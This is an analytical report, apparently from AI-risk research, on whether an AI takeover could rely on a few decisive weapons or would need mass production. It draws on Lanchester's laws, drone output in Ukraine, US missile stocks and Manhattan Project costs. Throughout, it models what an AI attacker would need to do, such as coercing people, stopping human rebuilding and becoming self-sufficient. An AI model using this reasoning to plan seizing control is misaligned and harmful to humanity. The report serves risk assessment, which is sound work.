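# Weapons and levers that can be decisive in small numbers, and whether they let an AI take over without efficient industry

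## The question and the terms it uses

Some weapons, most famously nuclear weapons, can settle a conflict in very small numbers. Pathogens, cyberattacks and the sabotage of vital infrastructure may belong in the same group, though it is debatable how far any of them has ever decided a conflict. Most weapons, such as rifles, shells and drones, change little individually, and a long war tends to go to whoever can keep making them.

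The difference matters in the debate over *AI takeover*, which means AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. An AI is software running on machines that people own, guard and can switch off. To overpower those people, it would need a way to act on the physical world. People disagree about whether this would take a vast industrial base or only a few units of the right weapon.

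### Slow factories and possible short cuts

People who doubt an early takeover often point to how slowly factories grow. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee guesses that going from one humanoid robot with all the needed abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones would take 10 to 20 years. He cites a simple wheeled delivery robot that looked ready to spread everywhere. Six years later, the company had grown a lot, but the robots still weren't everywhere. Cotra thinks robots mainly lack good enough brains, and she expects much faster progress than Lee does.

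The essay *Contra EY*, a reply to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes a similar case from aviation. The Wright brothers needed four years to build a working aeroplane, and another 23 passed before anyone mass-manufactured one. Quick successes such as Moderna's COVID vaccine, whose first batch came 45 days after scientists had sequenced the virus, rested on decades of earlier work. (The aviation dates are kinder to the other side than they look. Workshops turned out warplanes in very large numbers during the First World War, so a technology can matter in war well before its production becomes efficient.)

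Chip plants are a more current example. In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an engineer at Samsung imagines an AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed. The engineer estimates, while admitting the figure is a guess, that chip manufacturing would then grow by 8.4 to 9.1 percent a year over the next few years, against 7 percent without the AI. The gain is small because someone would still have to build the lithography machines, wait for concrete to cure and run real wafers through thousands of steps to learn why chips fail. Elon Musk said more generally in *Tesla warns on challenges of scaling up production* that scaling up a new technology is "1,000% to 10,000% harder than making a few prototypes."

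But if prototypes are that much easier, an attacker who needs only prototypes avoids most of the difficulty. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky lists several ways AI systems could win. They could build overwhelming amounts of military equipment, infiltrate computer systems so thoroughly that they could disable or control most other people's equipment, develop extremely powerful weapons, or do some of each. Only the first requires mass production. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025), a vice president of the research organisation RAND, warned a US Senate subcommittee about "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon", with a cyber capability as the example.

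Another reply disputes the premise that manufacturing must be slow. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points to algae, which are microscopic solar-powered factories that copy themselves and can double in number in less than a day. On this view, a superhuman AI might design machinery that grows the way algae do, without needing conventional factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, is less extreme and partly supports both sides. In its account, physical production starts later and grows more slowly than AI software, with years between the first perfect humanoid robot and the millionth. It also estimates that robots under capable AI control could at first double their numbers in about a year, while the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six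 years.

Whether an AI would need to make many of anything is a separate question from how fast it could do so. The evidence on speed is thin. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have thought hard about how good AI might get but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies would be for it to develop. It proposes fixing one technology and one set of assumptions about the AI, then estimating the time or resources required. It names only one public example of such work, on solar power. Until there is more, people are mostly relying on analogies, and nobody knows whether aeroplanes or algae are the better one.

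### What it means to manufacture something well

Being able to make something is different from being able to make it efficiently. Both can be seen in the detailed records of the B-17, an American heavy bomber of the Second World War, which Mishina reanalysed in *Learning by New Experiences*.

*Production volume* is the number of units a producer finishes. Boeing built 6,981 B-17s, nearly all in one Seattle plant, which delivered 362 in its best month.

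*Unit cost* is what it takes to produce one of them. The US government paid Boeing $242,200 for the first B-17E and $144,824 for the last B-17G, a better-equipped aircraft. (Those are prices, but the government lowered them because the planes had become easier to make.)

*Yield* is the share of units started that come out working. The Samsung engineer's example is a chip plant with a 70 percent yield, which throws away three chips in ten. For bombs, "yield" often means the energy of the blast, and the full term "explosive yield" avoids the confusion.

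A *learning curve* describes how the work per unit falls as a producer gains experience. The aircraft engineer T. P. Wright published the idea in 1936. In its usual form,

hours per unit = a × Y^b

where Y is the number of units built so far, a is the labour that the first unit takes and b is a negative number. For the B-17, Mishina's simplest estimate of b is −0.472. Since 2^−0.472 is about 0.72, each doubling of the running total cut the labour per airframe by roughly 28 percent. The five aircraft that Boeing delivered in September 1941 took 142,837 hours of direct labour apiece. By August 1944 the figure was 15,316.

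Mishina warns that this simple estimate is statistically biased, and that learning is hard to tell apart from economies of scale because a plant that has built more aircraft is usually also building them faster. The distinction hardly matters for an attacker who wants only a few units, because both kinds of gain come with volume and a small producer won't get either.

*Upstream industry* is the plants, materials, energy and skilled people that must exist before the first unit can be finished. Those first five B-17s of September 1941 were the first of the *production version*, but Boeing had already flown a prototype in 1935 and built 134 earlier B-17s. The company spent more than a year expanding its plant, tooling and workforce, and the government supplied the engines and guns from elsewhere.

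The labour figures show why the two sides of the AI dispute can end up arguing about different things. The five inefficient bombers took about 714,000 hours of direct labour. The 362 aircraft of the peak month would have taken more than 5.5 million hours even at the fewest hours per aircraft the plant ever achieved. A customer who wanted only five bombers could accept the very low productivity because the total labour was small, but would still have needed the plant, the engines and the six years since the prototype. A small producer can therefore often do without *industrial efficiency*, meaning high yield, low unit cost and high throughput. Upstream industry is much harder to do without, as the great expense of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, shows.

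### Four things that "decisive" can mean

Writers on AI and war use "decisive" to mean different things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase is "decisive strategic advantage", which *A critique of AI takeover scenarios* explains as humans being unable to stop an AI from doing as it wishes. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which is about rival states, uses a narrower test, under which a military advantage over a nuclear power is decisive only if it undermines that power's ability to credibly threaten nuclear retaliation. The Cold Takes essay uses "defeat" to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of humanity.

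A weapon that is very effective for one aim can be nearly useless for another, so this report separates four aims an attacker may have. The first is to destroy an opponent. The second is only to deny the opponent something, such as the use of its missiles or communications, while leaving the people alive. The third is to make the opponent comply, which means getting people to do things. The fourth is to hold control for years, through repairs, revolts and changes of mind.

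The economist Thomas Schelling drew the distinction that matters most here in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. An attacker can take what it wants or make the owner hand it over. Taking is *brute force*. A country can seize, expel, disarm, confine, exterminate or deny access if it is strong enough to overcome the victim's resistance, whatever the victim wants. Making the owner hand something over is *coercion*, which works on the victim's wants and fears. Brute force succeeds when the attacker uses it, but the power to hurt is most successful when held back, because harm already done gives nobody a reason to give in.

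Destruction and denial are brute force in this scheme, and compliance is coercion. Schelling writes, "Brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration." A guard can knock a prisoner out with a blow, but to make the prisoner walk to jail, the guard uses a hold that hurts until the prisoner cooperates. Coercion can get people to do nearly anything they are able to do, but only if they know what the coercer wants, expect harm if they refuse, and believe that giving in will spare them. It also fails if the two sides' interests are completely opposed. An AI could not coerce people who expected it to kill them whatever they did, even if it had terrible weapons.

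Coercion can prevent an action (*deterrence*) or force one (*compellence*). *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020) cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence works only about 35 percent of the time. Those attempts were between human governments, so we can't be very confident that the figure applies to an AI. The reason they fail probably does apply, because the target decides whether to give in, and Biddle argues that determination usually matters more than raw power. The United States tried to coerce North Vietnam in the 1960s, but North Vietnam ended up coercing the United States by making victory require more sacrifice than Americans would accept.

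Lasting control is the most demanding of the four aims. An army can remove a government, install another and manage the aftermath, but this demands so much that states reserve it for extreme situations. Schelling thought it obvious that the Soviet Union could destroy people and buildings in New York but could not take the city. Likewise, the United States could wreck Russia but could not conquer it and use its economy, except perhaps by threatening disaster until the Russians complied. An AI that still depended on people to run power stations and chip plants would be in much the same position, because it could not obtain their collaboration by brute force. It would have to coerce people, win them over by some other means, or first become *self-sufficient*, able to maintain and reproduce itself with no humans alive.

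### How many units an attacker needs

A simple relation ties the weapon to the industry behind it:

units needed = effect required / (effect per unit × chance that a unit succeeds)

Suppose an army has to stop 1,000 vehicles. Half of its weapons work, and each of those stops one vehicle, so the army needs 2,000 weapons. If each working weapon stopped 100 vehicles, 20 weapons would be enough. When each weapon has only a small effect, an army needs a huge number of them, which is why Ukraine makes drones by the million.

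The chance of success depends on yield and on everything that can go wrong after a unit leaves the factory. An attacker who needs five working units has to start six at a yield of 90 percent and fifty at 10 percent, which is wasteful but often bearable. An attacker who needs a million working units has to start 1.1 million at the high yield and 10 million at the low one. The penalty for bad manufacturing is about ninefold in both cases, but it is likely to ruin only the attacker who needs a million.

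Small numbers have a weakness of their own, because the relation deals in averages and a handful of units may not average out. If an attacker needs one success and each unit has an even chance, the formula gives two units. Both will fail a quarter of the time. The number that gives at least one success with confidence c, when each unit succeeds with probability p, is

n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

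rounded up. For 95 percent confidence at even odds, that comes to five. Even this assumes that the units fail independently. A *common-cause failure*, a single flaw that makes all units of a kind fail together, defeats every spare at once, and an attacker with a new and barely tested weapon has particular reason to fear one.

The numerator, the effect required, is harder to estimate than the rest of the formula. For destruction or denial, a planner can at least try to estimate it. For compliance, it depends on what the victims will endure, which the attacker can misjudge badly. Lasting control has no single total, because the attacker needs some amount of effect every year. That may require new units every year, in which case the attacker needs continuing production and not just a one-off stockpile.

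An attacker that cannot make many units has to make each one more effective, and there are four main ways to do it. Nuclear weapons concentrate energy, so one device does as much damage as a large fleet of bombers. Pathogens replicate, so the attacker makes a small amount and infection produces the rest inside the victims. Software takes almost no effort to copy, so one program can act on many machines, though one flaw or one patch can stop it on all of them. Sabotage relies on the target's position in a network. A modest attack on a *critical node*, a part whose loss stops much of the rest from working, does disproportionate damage as long as the owners have no spare or workaround.

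## Why wars of attrition reward mass production

An attacker whose weapons each do little damage has to fight by *attrition*, in which each side tries to wear down the other's people and equipment faster than the other can replace them. In 1914, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out the best-known explanation of why numbers matter so much in this kind of fighting, and he included it in his book *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916).

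### Lanchester's square law

Lanchester began with sword fighting, where each man can only fight the person in front of him, so most of a larger army's extra men stand behind the line and wait. With guns, many men can shoot at one. The larger side then gains twice, because it fires more shots and each of its members has fewer enemies shooting at him.

Suppose Red has R units and Blue has B. Each Red unit destroys r Blue units a day, and each Blue unit destroys b Red units a day. The losses are then

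dR/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −rR

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and gives rR dR = bB dB. Integrating both sides gives

rR² − bB² = constant

A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness per unit multiplied by the *square* of its numbers. Since the difference between the two strengths stays the same throughout the battle, the side that starts stronger still has units left when the other has none.

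If 1,000 units fight 700 equally good ones to the end, the larger side has √(1,000² − 700²), or about 714, units left. It loses about 286 units while destroying 700. In a series of one-against-one duels, it would have lost 700.

This formula squares numbers but not quality, so better units make up poorly for smaller numbers. A side outnumbered two to one needs units four times as effective to break even. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) works through a case in which the smaller side loses even though its units are three times as effective. Lanchester's own example was a machine-gunner who does as much damage as sixteen riflemen. Under Lanchester's law, it takes 250 of these machine-gunners to replace 1,000 riflemen, rather than the 63 or so that their firepower alone would suggest. The enemy aims at each machine-gunner the fire it would have spread over four riflemen, so each machine-gunner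 lasts only a quarter as long.

These equations describe one battle that nobody joins late. Wars go on long enough for factories to matter, and factories are easy to add. Let all units be equal, with each destroying k enemy units a day, and let the two sides' factories deliver P_R and P_B new units a day:

dR/dt = P_R − kB

dB/dt = P_B − kR

Subtracting the second from the first shows that Red's lead, R − B, changes at the rate k(R − B) + (P_R − P_B). Red pulls ahead and eventually wins if, at the start,

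R + P_R/k > B + P_B/k

Each side's effective strength is thus its opening stock plus 1/k days of production, where 1/k is the number of days a unit needs on average to destroy an enemy unit. If that takes 100 days, a side with 700 units can match a side with 1,000 by building three more a day than its enemy. If it takes only two days, the smaller side would have to build 150 more a day. The slower the war, the more production matters relative to opening stock, which is why a country with little industry usually hopes for a short war.

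### How well the law fits real battles

The square law assumes that every unit can shoot at every enemy unit, switches to a new target as soon as the old one falls, and stays equally effective throughout. It also assumes that nobody hides, retreats or runs out of ammunition. Lanchester warned that because the law is based on averages, it doesn't hold strictly for a few units.

When soldiers fire into an area without seeing their targets, the advantage of concentration disappears. Lanchester derived a *linear law* for this case, in which a force's strength is the effectiveness of each soldier multiplied by the number of soldiers, not by its square. In one example, 100 machine-gunners face 1,200 riflemen. At long range, with both sides firing into an area, the riflemen lose sixteen men for every machine-gunner and are sure to lose. But if they charge and half of them die on the way, the 600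 who arrive can pick out individual targets. Their strength is then 600², or 360,000, against 16 × 100², or 160,000, for the machine-gunners, so the riflemen win.

Lanchester also excluded small forces that are dug in or hidden from the square law. MacKay adds the case of a few very effective units surrounded by so many enemies that the enemies get in each other's way. The linear law may describe that fight better, at least in its early stages. Under the square law, a small force is therefore at the greatest disadvantage when it fights in the open, which a small attacker has good reason to avoid.

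Lanchester's square law has done best on the battle of Iwo Jima, the Pacific island that American forces took from Japan in 1945. In *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima*, Stymfal (2022) repeated Engel's 1954 test and found that the law accounts for more than 99 percent of the variation in American troop numbers. The fitted figures imply that each Japanese defender was about five times as effective as each American. The defenders still lost, because the Americans landed about 73,000 troops against 21,500. Under the square law, that 3.4-to-1 advantage in numbers is worth about 11.5 to 1, which is more than enough to outweigh the defenders' fivefold advantage in effectiveness.

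That result is weaker evidence for the law than it appears, because Stymfal also found that the linear law accounts for about 90 percent of the variation and that a wide range of other formulas account for more than 99 percent. The daily records also cover only the American side, and the Japanese numbers come from the model itself.

Larger land battles fit worse. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, tried the basic versions on two great battles of the Second World War and found that none fitted particularly well or consistently beat the others. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) rejects both the square and the linear law for the Ardennes. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests on land battles, none of which established the square law, though all nine relied on data that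 the institute's own researchers had assembled. (The article adds that Lanchester didn't think the law should apply to ground combat. That goes too far, since he wrote that it applied "broadly, if imperfectly" to military operations and more strictly at sea.)

MacKay suspects that this is partly due to the data, because good records tend to come from a string of small engagements and not from one large mêlée. He also reports an analysis of many battles in which the best-fitting exponent is about 0.7, not 2. With that exponent, a side outnumbered two to one would need units only about 1.6 times as good, not four times. More units help in every version, but how much is very uncertain, and the fourfold figure comes from an idealised battle.

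### Cheap precision in Ukraine

For decades, accurate weapons were too expensive to have in large numbers. After the 1991 Gulf War, Western forces replaced large quantities of older weapons with a small number of precise ones. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026), by the former Ukrainian defence minister Zagorodnyuk, describes this shift and argues that Ukraine has ended the trade-off between precision and quantity. Commercial parts, open-source software and simple designs have made precise weapons cheap enough for a country to have in bulk. The result is usually called *precise mass*, meaning large numbers of cheap weapons that are each accurate enough to hit a chosen target.

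The typical example is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target using video from its camera. It does about the same job as a shell, but the pilot aims it at a single vehicle or soldier, so it is closer to Lanchester's aimed fire than a barrage is.

Ukraine reportedly made and deployed about 4 million drones in 2025, according to Zagorodnyuk. Everyone agrees that output has risen a lot since then, but the figures for 2026 range widely:

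- In June, TechRadar's *More than any other country in the world* reported that the industry was on course for 5 or 6 million.
- In July, President Volodymyr Zelensky put production at 10 million a year and promised 20 million, as TechRadar's *L’Ukraine veut produire jusqu’à 20 millions de drones* reported.
- In November, a Ukrainian serviceman and former member of parliament gave a figure of 8 to 9 million for FPV drones alone in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026).

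Some of these are capacities or plans, which are easier to announce than finished drones. The firmest sign of growth may be the figure in Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). The ministry's procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones by October as in the same period of 2025. Despite the headline, this figure measures purchases, not production.

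Zagorodnyuk writes that drone units make up 20 percent of Ukraine's force and cause over 80 percent of the enemy's casualties. In July, TechRadar quoted a newer claim by the Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov that drones had hit more than 800,000 verified targets in 2026 and helped kill or seriously wound about 167,000 Russian soldiers. Outsiders can't easily check either claim.

Even so, these figures allow a rough calculation. At 5 to 10 million drones a year, Ukraine would have made 2.5 to 5 million in half a year. If it used most of them, that works out to roughly 15 to 30 drones for each Russian soldier killed or seriously wounded. Each drone is precise, but most are lost to jamming or bad weather, miss, or are aimed at targets other than soldiers.

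Russia also relies on mass for longer-range attacks. Since late 2022 it has sent waves of Shaheds, one-way attack drones that Iran developed and Russia now builds. Each wave used to contain hundreds of drones, but Zagorodnyuk reported that by April 2026 the number had reached almost 1,000 in a single night.

Large Ukrainian companies assemble several thousand drones a day from commercial components, in factories that don't look much like Boeing's B-17 plant. They still depend on upstream industry, much of it owned by others. Ukraine started by converting Chinese-made drones, and its plans for 2027 and beyond depend on foreign money and a steady supply of parts.

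### Missiles and interceptors in the Iran war

The United States has the opposite problem, because its weapons are excellent but it makes them slowly. On 28 February 2026 it and Israel attacked Iran, and the first phase of the war lasted 39 days. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, has tracked how the fighting affected American weapon stocks.

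*Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, a May analysis by Park and the retired Marine colonel Mark Cancian, estimated that US forces had fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk long-range cruise missiles. Recent production was below 200 a year. US forces had also used up large numbers of Patriot and THAAD interceptors, which shoot down incoming missiles.

| Weapon | Recent output per year | Planned capacity per year | When US stocks recover |
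|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | Under 200 | Over 1,000 | Late 2030 |
| THAAD | 96 | 400 | End of 2029 |
| Patriot (newest type) | About 650, half of them for allies | 2,000 | Mid-2029 or later |

Output is low mainly because the Pentagon used to order so little. It bought an average of 86 Tomahawks a year over the past decade, so manufacturers had no reason to keep bigger plants. Congress and the administration are now willing to pay, and the remaining obstacle is time. Officials need months to sign a contract, and Tomahawks then take 34 months to start arriving. In an interview quoted by Army Times, Cancian said Congress had funded the missiles reaching the military in July 2026 back in 2023. The worst bottleneck is the supply of solid rocket motors, according to Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'*.

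CSIS updated its estimates after fighting resumed in the summer. In *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, Park estimated that fewer than 1,000 Patriot and about 250 THAAD interceptors remained, and saw no good alternative to either against ballistic missiles. Stars and Stripes (2026) gave the detailed ranges as 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors, about a third of the prewar stock, and 234 to 278 THAAD interceptors, down from 452.

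Inventories are secret, so CSIS estimates them from budget documents and other public information, and its numbers may be wrong. In early December, El Balad's *نيويورك تايمز* relayed a New York Times report in which officials said the military had used more than 1,500 Patriots and had just under 1,700 left. CSIS estimates similar use but a much smaller remaining stock. In November, *Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026) still described a few kinds of munition as critically short.

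CSIS's *Last Rounds?* concluded in April that the United States still had enough missiles to keep fighting Iran under any plausible scenario, and that the danger lay in a later war, above all one against China. The Pentagon denied that its capabilities had diminished. But low stocks can constrain a government long before they run out. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026) recounts that a shortage of interceptors reportedly helped persuade President Trump to call off a major attack on Iran in July. If the report is right, attrition helped spare Iran an attack that it could not have prevented by winning a battle.

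### How cheap attackers drain costly defences

Analysts often describe this kind of contest with a *cost-exchange ratio*, the defender's cost of stopping one weapon divided by the attacker's cost of sending it. Gulf News reports that a Patriot interceptor costs $3 million to $4 million and a THAAD interceptor up to $12 million. If an attack drone costs, say, $50,000, shooting it down with one $3 million Patriot gives a ratio of 60 to 1.

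The supply of interceptors can be a bigger problem than their price. Shooting down 1,000 drones in one night with Patriots would use more interceptors than the manufacturer currently makes in a year, even if every shot hit, and more money could not fix that shortage quickly. Ukraine therefore saves its Patriots for ballistic missiles and uses cheaper weapons against drones, including small drones that ram or blow up other drones. Kyiv Independent's *War in Iran has used up half of US Patriot and THAAD* notes that Ukrainians have complained persistently about American forces firing Patriots at Shahed drones.

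Defenders who run low on interceptors also let more missiles through. They can fire several interceptors at each incoming missile, but a shortage may force them to fire fewer, according to AP's *Recent fighting with Iran further draws down key US air defense stockpiles* (2026). If each interceptor has an independent 80 percent chance of hitting, firing three lets through 0.8 percent of missiles, while firing two lets through 4 percent. Cancian expects only a small increase in the number of missiles that get through, but the attacker gets that increase without spending more.

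The cost-exchange ratio can mislead, though. A commander deciding whether to fire compares the interceptor's price with the damage the drone would do, and $3 million is worth spending to save a barracks or an irreplaceable radar. A rich country can also accept a very unfavourable ratio for a long time against a poor one. Cheap drones exhaust an expensive defence only if the attacker can keep sending them after the defender's stock and production of interceptors have fallen behind. An attacker therefore needs many drones to exploit a favourable ratio, and one with only 30 would gain little from it.

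### Whether mass wins wars

Mass has not won the war in Ukraine for either side, and two analysts have warned against expecting it to. The political scientist Stephen Biddle (not the Biddle who wrote on coercion) argued in his 2004 book *Military Power* that how an army uses its forces matters more than their number or technology. Troops who spread out, use cover and move while their own side suppresses enemy fire can survive firepower that would destroy troops in the open. Michael Kofman, who studies the Russian military, has stressed that drones in Ukraine complement mines, artillery and infantry rather than replace them.

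Russian tactics give this view some support. UA.News reports that Russian assault groups, which once numbered in the dozens, now often consist of a few people. Biddle would expect an army to disperse like this under heavy fire, and doing so violates Lanchester's assumption that every soldier is exposed to attack. Russian infantry still takes ground this way, though slowly.

Zagorodnyuk accepts that armour and artillery remain necessary, but doesn't think this undermines his argument. Earlier military revolutions also changed the balance of what an army needs without making every older weapon useless. Without cheap, precise weapons, an army's old methods may now stop working. He also rejects the idea that drones are only a poor country's air force, and points to the trouble that Iranian drones have caused for American and Gulf forces.

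The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Ukraine and Russia both have precise mass, so the advantage largely cancels out and skill and willingness to take losses matter more at the margin, but a side that stopped producing drones would soon be at a disadvantage. CSIS judged in July that Iranian attacks had caused casualties and extensive damage to bases without reducing American operations, so draining the other side's interceptors was not enough to defeat it. (Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz was a different kind of pressure.) Mass production looks close to necessary in a long war between capable opponents, but it clearly isn't sufficient.

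### What a single blow has to do

An attacker without factories can't win this kind of war and has to avoid it. Destroying a large part of the enemy's forces at the outset often isn't enough to avoid it, as the equation with production shows. Suppose an attacker has 50 units and no factories, while a defender has 1,000 units and builds five more a day. A unit again needs 100 days to destroy an enemy unit. If a surprise attack destroys 95 percent of the defender's stock, each side has 50 units. But the defender's production is worth another 500 units, so the attacker still loses, and would lose even if the surprise attack had destroyed all 1,000.

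Japan made roughly this mistake in 1941. Its attack on Pearl Harbor sank or damaged all eight American battleships there but could not reach the mainland shipyards, which then built far more warships than Japan could.

A strike avoids a war of attrition only if it prevents the opponent from replacing its losses for as long as the attacker needs, or coerces the opponent's government into giving up while its factories still stand. It can prevent replacement by destroying the means of production, or by killing or scattering the people who run them.

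How long the effect lasts depends on what the victims lost. An army may need three years to replace its THAAD interceptors but only a day to replace a few thousand FPV drones. Replacements can also come from other regions or countries. During the Iran war, the Pentagon moved weapons from Asia and Europe to the Middle East, and Ukraine has fought for years with other countries' missiles.

If an AI tried to take over, humanity would have no outside allies, but it would have factories in dozens of countries. The AI would have to stop people from replacing their losses nearly everywhere at once, and keep stopping them until it had either no enemies left or its own robot factories.

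## What it takes to make a few working weapons

An attacker who hopes to win with a single strike needs few weapons, so it may be able to afford a production process in which most units fail. If only 5 percent of the units it starts end up working, it has to start about 200 to get ten working weapons, which would cost $200,000 at $1,000 per unit started. At the same success rate and unit cost, making four million working weapons, roughly the number of drones that Ukraine reportedly made in 2025, would mean starting 80 million and spending $80 billion.

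Luck matters more in the small batch than in a run of 80 million, where good and bad luck almost entirely cancel out. Two hundred starts give ten working units on average, but the chance of getting at least ten is only a little better than even. To be 95 percent sure of ten, the producer needs about 310 starts, which is roughly half again as many but still cheap.

A producer can tolerate a low production yield only if each attempt uses few resources. If each unit uses up material that takes a month to produce, 200 attempts take almost 17 years. The producer also has to know which units work. A factory can switch on a radio to check it and then sell it, but firing a warhead destroys it. An attacker with 200 warheads, ten of which work, can't tell which ten they are and has to deliver all 200.

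### The industry behind three bombs

The Manhattan Project is the best-documented case of a huge industry making only a few weapons. By August 1945 it had produced three devices, one tested in New Mexico and two dropped on Japan.

The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, according to a once-secret personnel report cited in the historian Alex Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). Less than two years earlier, the bomb had been little more than a theory. Far more people worked on the project in total, because workers kept quitting or getting fired. Monthly turnover among construction crews was 17 percent at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and 20 percent at Hanford in Washington state. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by the end of the war, or nearly 0.4 percent of all Americans. This figure is rough,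 because it assumes one average turnover rate for all the sites and may count people twice if they left and came back. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for a couple of thousand people at most.

The money went to much the same places as the people. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, sets out the spending through the end of 1945, using the table in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*:

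| What the money paid for | Millions of dollars at the time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (enriched uranium) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Raw materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy-water plants | 27 | 1% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went to the two sites that produced the nuclear material. Only 4 percent went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that most histories concentrate on. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

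Wellerstein also divides the spending into plant, which took 73 percent, and operations, which took the rest. The original accounts don't define these terms, but plant probably means construction and other one-off purchases, while operations means wages, electricity and the like. The split matters because the cost of making n units is roughly

total cost = F + v × n

where F is what the producer must spend before finishing any units and v is the extra cost of each one. An attacker who wants fewer weapons saves on v × n but still has to pay F. For the Manhattan Project, F was about $1.4 billion.

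Divided among three devices, the total cost is about $630 million each, enough to buy more than 4,300 B-17 bombers at the last price the government paid Boeing. A fourth device would have cost far less, because the plants already existed and had begun making material for it. But a builder has to pay for the first device, including the plants, before it can make a cheaper fourth.

The project was also wasteful, largely on purpose. Nobody knew at the start which way of producing the material would work, so the managers built several enormous plants at once. They built heavy-water plants in case another material failed, then hardly used the heavy water. After the New Mexico test, Oppenheimer suggested reworking the uranium from one finished bomb into several bombs that each needed less of it. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, refused because it would have taken time. The original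 guess at the cost was $400 million, according to an account published by the Federation of American Scientists, and the final cost was about five times that.

The Manhattan Project is fair evidence for the view that an AI could do without industrial efficiency. It produced working weapons despite low output, very high unit costs and duplicated plants. However, it could not have done so without upstream industry.

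The burden of that industry depended on the size of the economy supporting it. In its most expensive year, the project took about 1 percent of federal spending and 0.4 percent of the country's economic output, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009). The project also used less electricity than people often claim. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer who ran the project's district, wrote in his memoirs that Oak Ridge used one-seventh of the power generated in the United States. Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, checked this against the records and found the true figure was about 0.9 percent at the wartime peak. (Nichols may have been thinking of the regional power authority's capacity, of which Oak Ridge could draw about an eighth.) Even so, by the end of July 1945 a single plant at Oak Ridge had used about 100 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb released.

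Spending that peaked at 0.4 percent of economic output was a modest burden for the United States government during a world war, but it would be an enormous one for an attacker who had to find the money, machinery and workers without a government's help. The project stayed secret from most of the public and even from most of its own workers, but it had help from a few politicians, who approved the funds and kept the rest of Congress quiet. Even with that help, it failed to keep out Soviet spies.

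### How much knowledge would have saved

An AI would presumably know much more than the scientists of 1942 did, so it might not need to repeat their detours. There is some evidence on how much that would save.

Germany came nowhere near an atomic bomb in the Second World War because it never moved from laboratory work to industrial production. Wellerstein thinks its scientists were mistaken on some points and behind on others, but not hopelessly so.

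The Soviet Union had even better knowledge, because its spies had obtained a lot of information about the American design and, after Hiroshima, everyone knew that a bomb was possible. Wellerstein has nevertheless seen estimates that the Soviet project used about 600,000 people, more than the American one. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet economy was poorer, war had wrecked much of it, and the state could use forced labour. But the Soviet Union clearly still had to build the plants, even with stolen designs.

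The Americans could have avoided some duplication if they had known in advance which plant to build, but each of the three largest cost between $390 million and $512 million, so even one would have been a huge construction project. Other countries have since built bombs with smaller programmes, but so far only states have succeeded.

How much upstream industry an attacker needs depends much more on the kind of weapon than on the number made. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case because they need so much. Someone who writes malicious software can use existing computers, and making pathogens takes much less equipment than making nuclear weapons, though the Soviet biological weapons programme still employed tens of thousands of people.

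### Spare copies and shared flaws

Once an attacker has a few weapons, they have to work when it uses them. If each of n units succeeds with probability p, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

This rises quickly, so even unreliable weapons look good in small batches. But units of the same design can also share a flaw. If there is a probability q that a common-cause failure disables all of them, the chance of at least one success falls to

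(1 − q) × [1 − (1 − p)^n]

Each extra copy brings the term in square brackets closer to 1 but doesn't change the 1 − q in front of it. The table uses units that each have a 50 percent chance of working, first without a shared flaw and then with a 30 percent risk of one.

| Units used | Independent failures only | With a 30% risk of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 35% |
| 2 | 75% | 53% |
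| 5 | 97% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 69.9% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | Just under 70% |

If a design has a 30 percent risk of a fatal flaw, building more copies can't raise the attacker's chance of success above 70 percent, because every copy would share the flaw. Adding a second design with the same risk raises that limit to 91 percent if the risks are unrelated, since both designs would be flawed only 9 percent of the time. But the attacker then has to develop two weapons, and a team that makes a wrong assumption may well build it into both.

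The formula also overstates the attacker's chances, because it requires only one success. To stop people from rebuilding, an attacker would need many successes, nearly everywhere at once. If an attacker has to succeed in ten places and each independent attempt has a 90 percent chance, all ten succeed only 35 percent of the time.

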